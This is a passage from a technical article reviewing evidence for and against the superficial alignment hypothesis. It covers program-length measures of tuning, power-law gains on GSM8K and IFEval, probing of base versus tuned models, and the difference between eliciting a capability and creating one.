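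Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this measure to criticise the output-layer test. When they trained only the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on GSM8K, the resulting program was longer and less accurate than the alternatives. In Llama-2-7B, the last layer has about 131 million weights, or 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, so a change to it is not small. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a linear map can extract it. A prompt with a few hundred bits of examples can affect the computation in every layer.

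The reported program lengths are only upper bounds, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. Another limitation is that the tuned models had training data for both GSM8K and IFEval.

For IFEval, Vergara-Browne and colleagues drew their training responses from a tuned model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, and kept only those that passed the checks. A short program can therefore contain examples that would have been harder to produce without tuning. IFEval also checks only form, so 25 million bits is not an estimate of what a generally helpful assistant requires.

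### More examples keep helping

If tuning only teaches format, its benefits should level off after a small number of examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral with up to 10,000 examples per task. The score P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the fitted values are a = 19.47 and b = 7.66. The curve gives 36% correct after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, so each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by 1.35. On IFEval, the factor is 1.21 with training data that contains many explicit constraints and 1.12 with Dolly's more ordinary instructions. The law can hold only over a limited range, since no score can exceed 100%.

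GPT-4o sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell sharply within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the models trained on more data.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the maths model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA model's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time. On questions that required combining two facts, however, it chose the more accurate model. Win rates can make a small general dataset look sufficient even when most of the tuned model's answers are wrong. Much of the early evidence for the hypothesis came from win rates.

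Tuning can also improve how a model uses information that was not in its pretraining data. Raghavendra and colleagues put facts about recent events into the prompt and asked questions that took one further step to answer. The base model got 34% right, while a version tuned on multi-step questions, none about these events, got 71%.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that steady improvement contradicts the hypothesis only if the hypothesis claims that a few examples produce the best possible score. A task may need little information for a good score and far more for a very good one. In their own results, the first 545 bytes contribute much more than the next 150,000. The two groups therefore have compatible findings and disagree mainly about what "superficial" should mean.

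### Why the measures can disagree

The number of tokens a change affects can be much larger or smaller than the number of bits needed to specify the change. An instruction to answer in French takes few bits but changes nearly every token. Turning a weak chess engine into a strong one may change only one move in 20 but require a long program. In the Qwen experiment, the 38 corrections per solution amount to a few hundred bits for one problem, but a program has to produce the right corrections for every problem.

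The amount of information in a network and its location can also change independently. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether tuning changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. It compared six base models with their tuned versions on two kinds of judgment: whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, and whether a statement, sometimes containing "not", was true. Linear classifiers trained on the models' internal states measured what the models represented.

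The classifiers separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect this until tuning corrected them. The classifiers also did well on authorship, but the models' answers were poor and often reversed, and tuning made them worse on average. In both cases, the information was present before tuning, which mainly changed how the models used it.

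This supports the hypothesis about knowledge, but the change also involved layers before the final ones. For authorship, Laubrock traced it to weights in the early layers of the two models that had a checkpoint for each stage of tuning. For true and false statements, it came from the middle layers. Adjusting only the last layer could fail to reproduce such a change, even if the change added no knowledge and took few bits to describe.

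None of the three measures directly shows whether tuning created an ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making accessible behavior more likely from expanding the set of behaviors a model can reach. It argues that supervised tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either.

A base model can be very unlikely to write a response even when each token in it is likely. If it gave each of the 38 decisive tokens in a solution a probability of 20%, it would choose all of them about once in 4 × 10²⁶ attempts. The problems are still within its reach, because other correct solutions exist and it finds one 8% of the time. But if a response had no such alternatives, agreement on nearly every token would be of little practical use to someone sampling from the base model.
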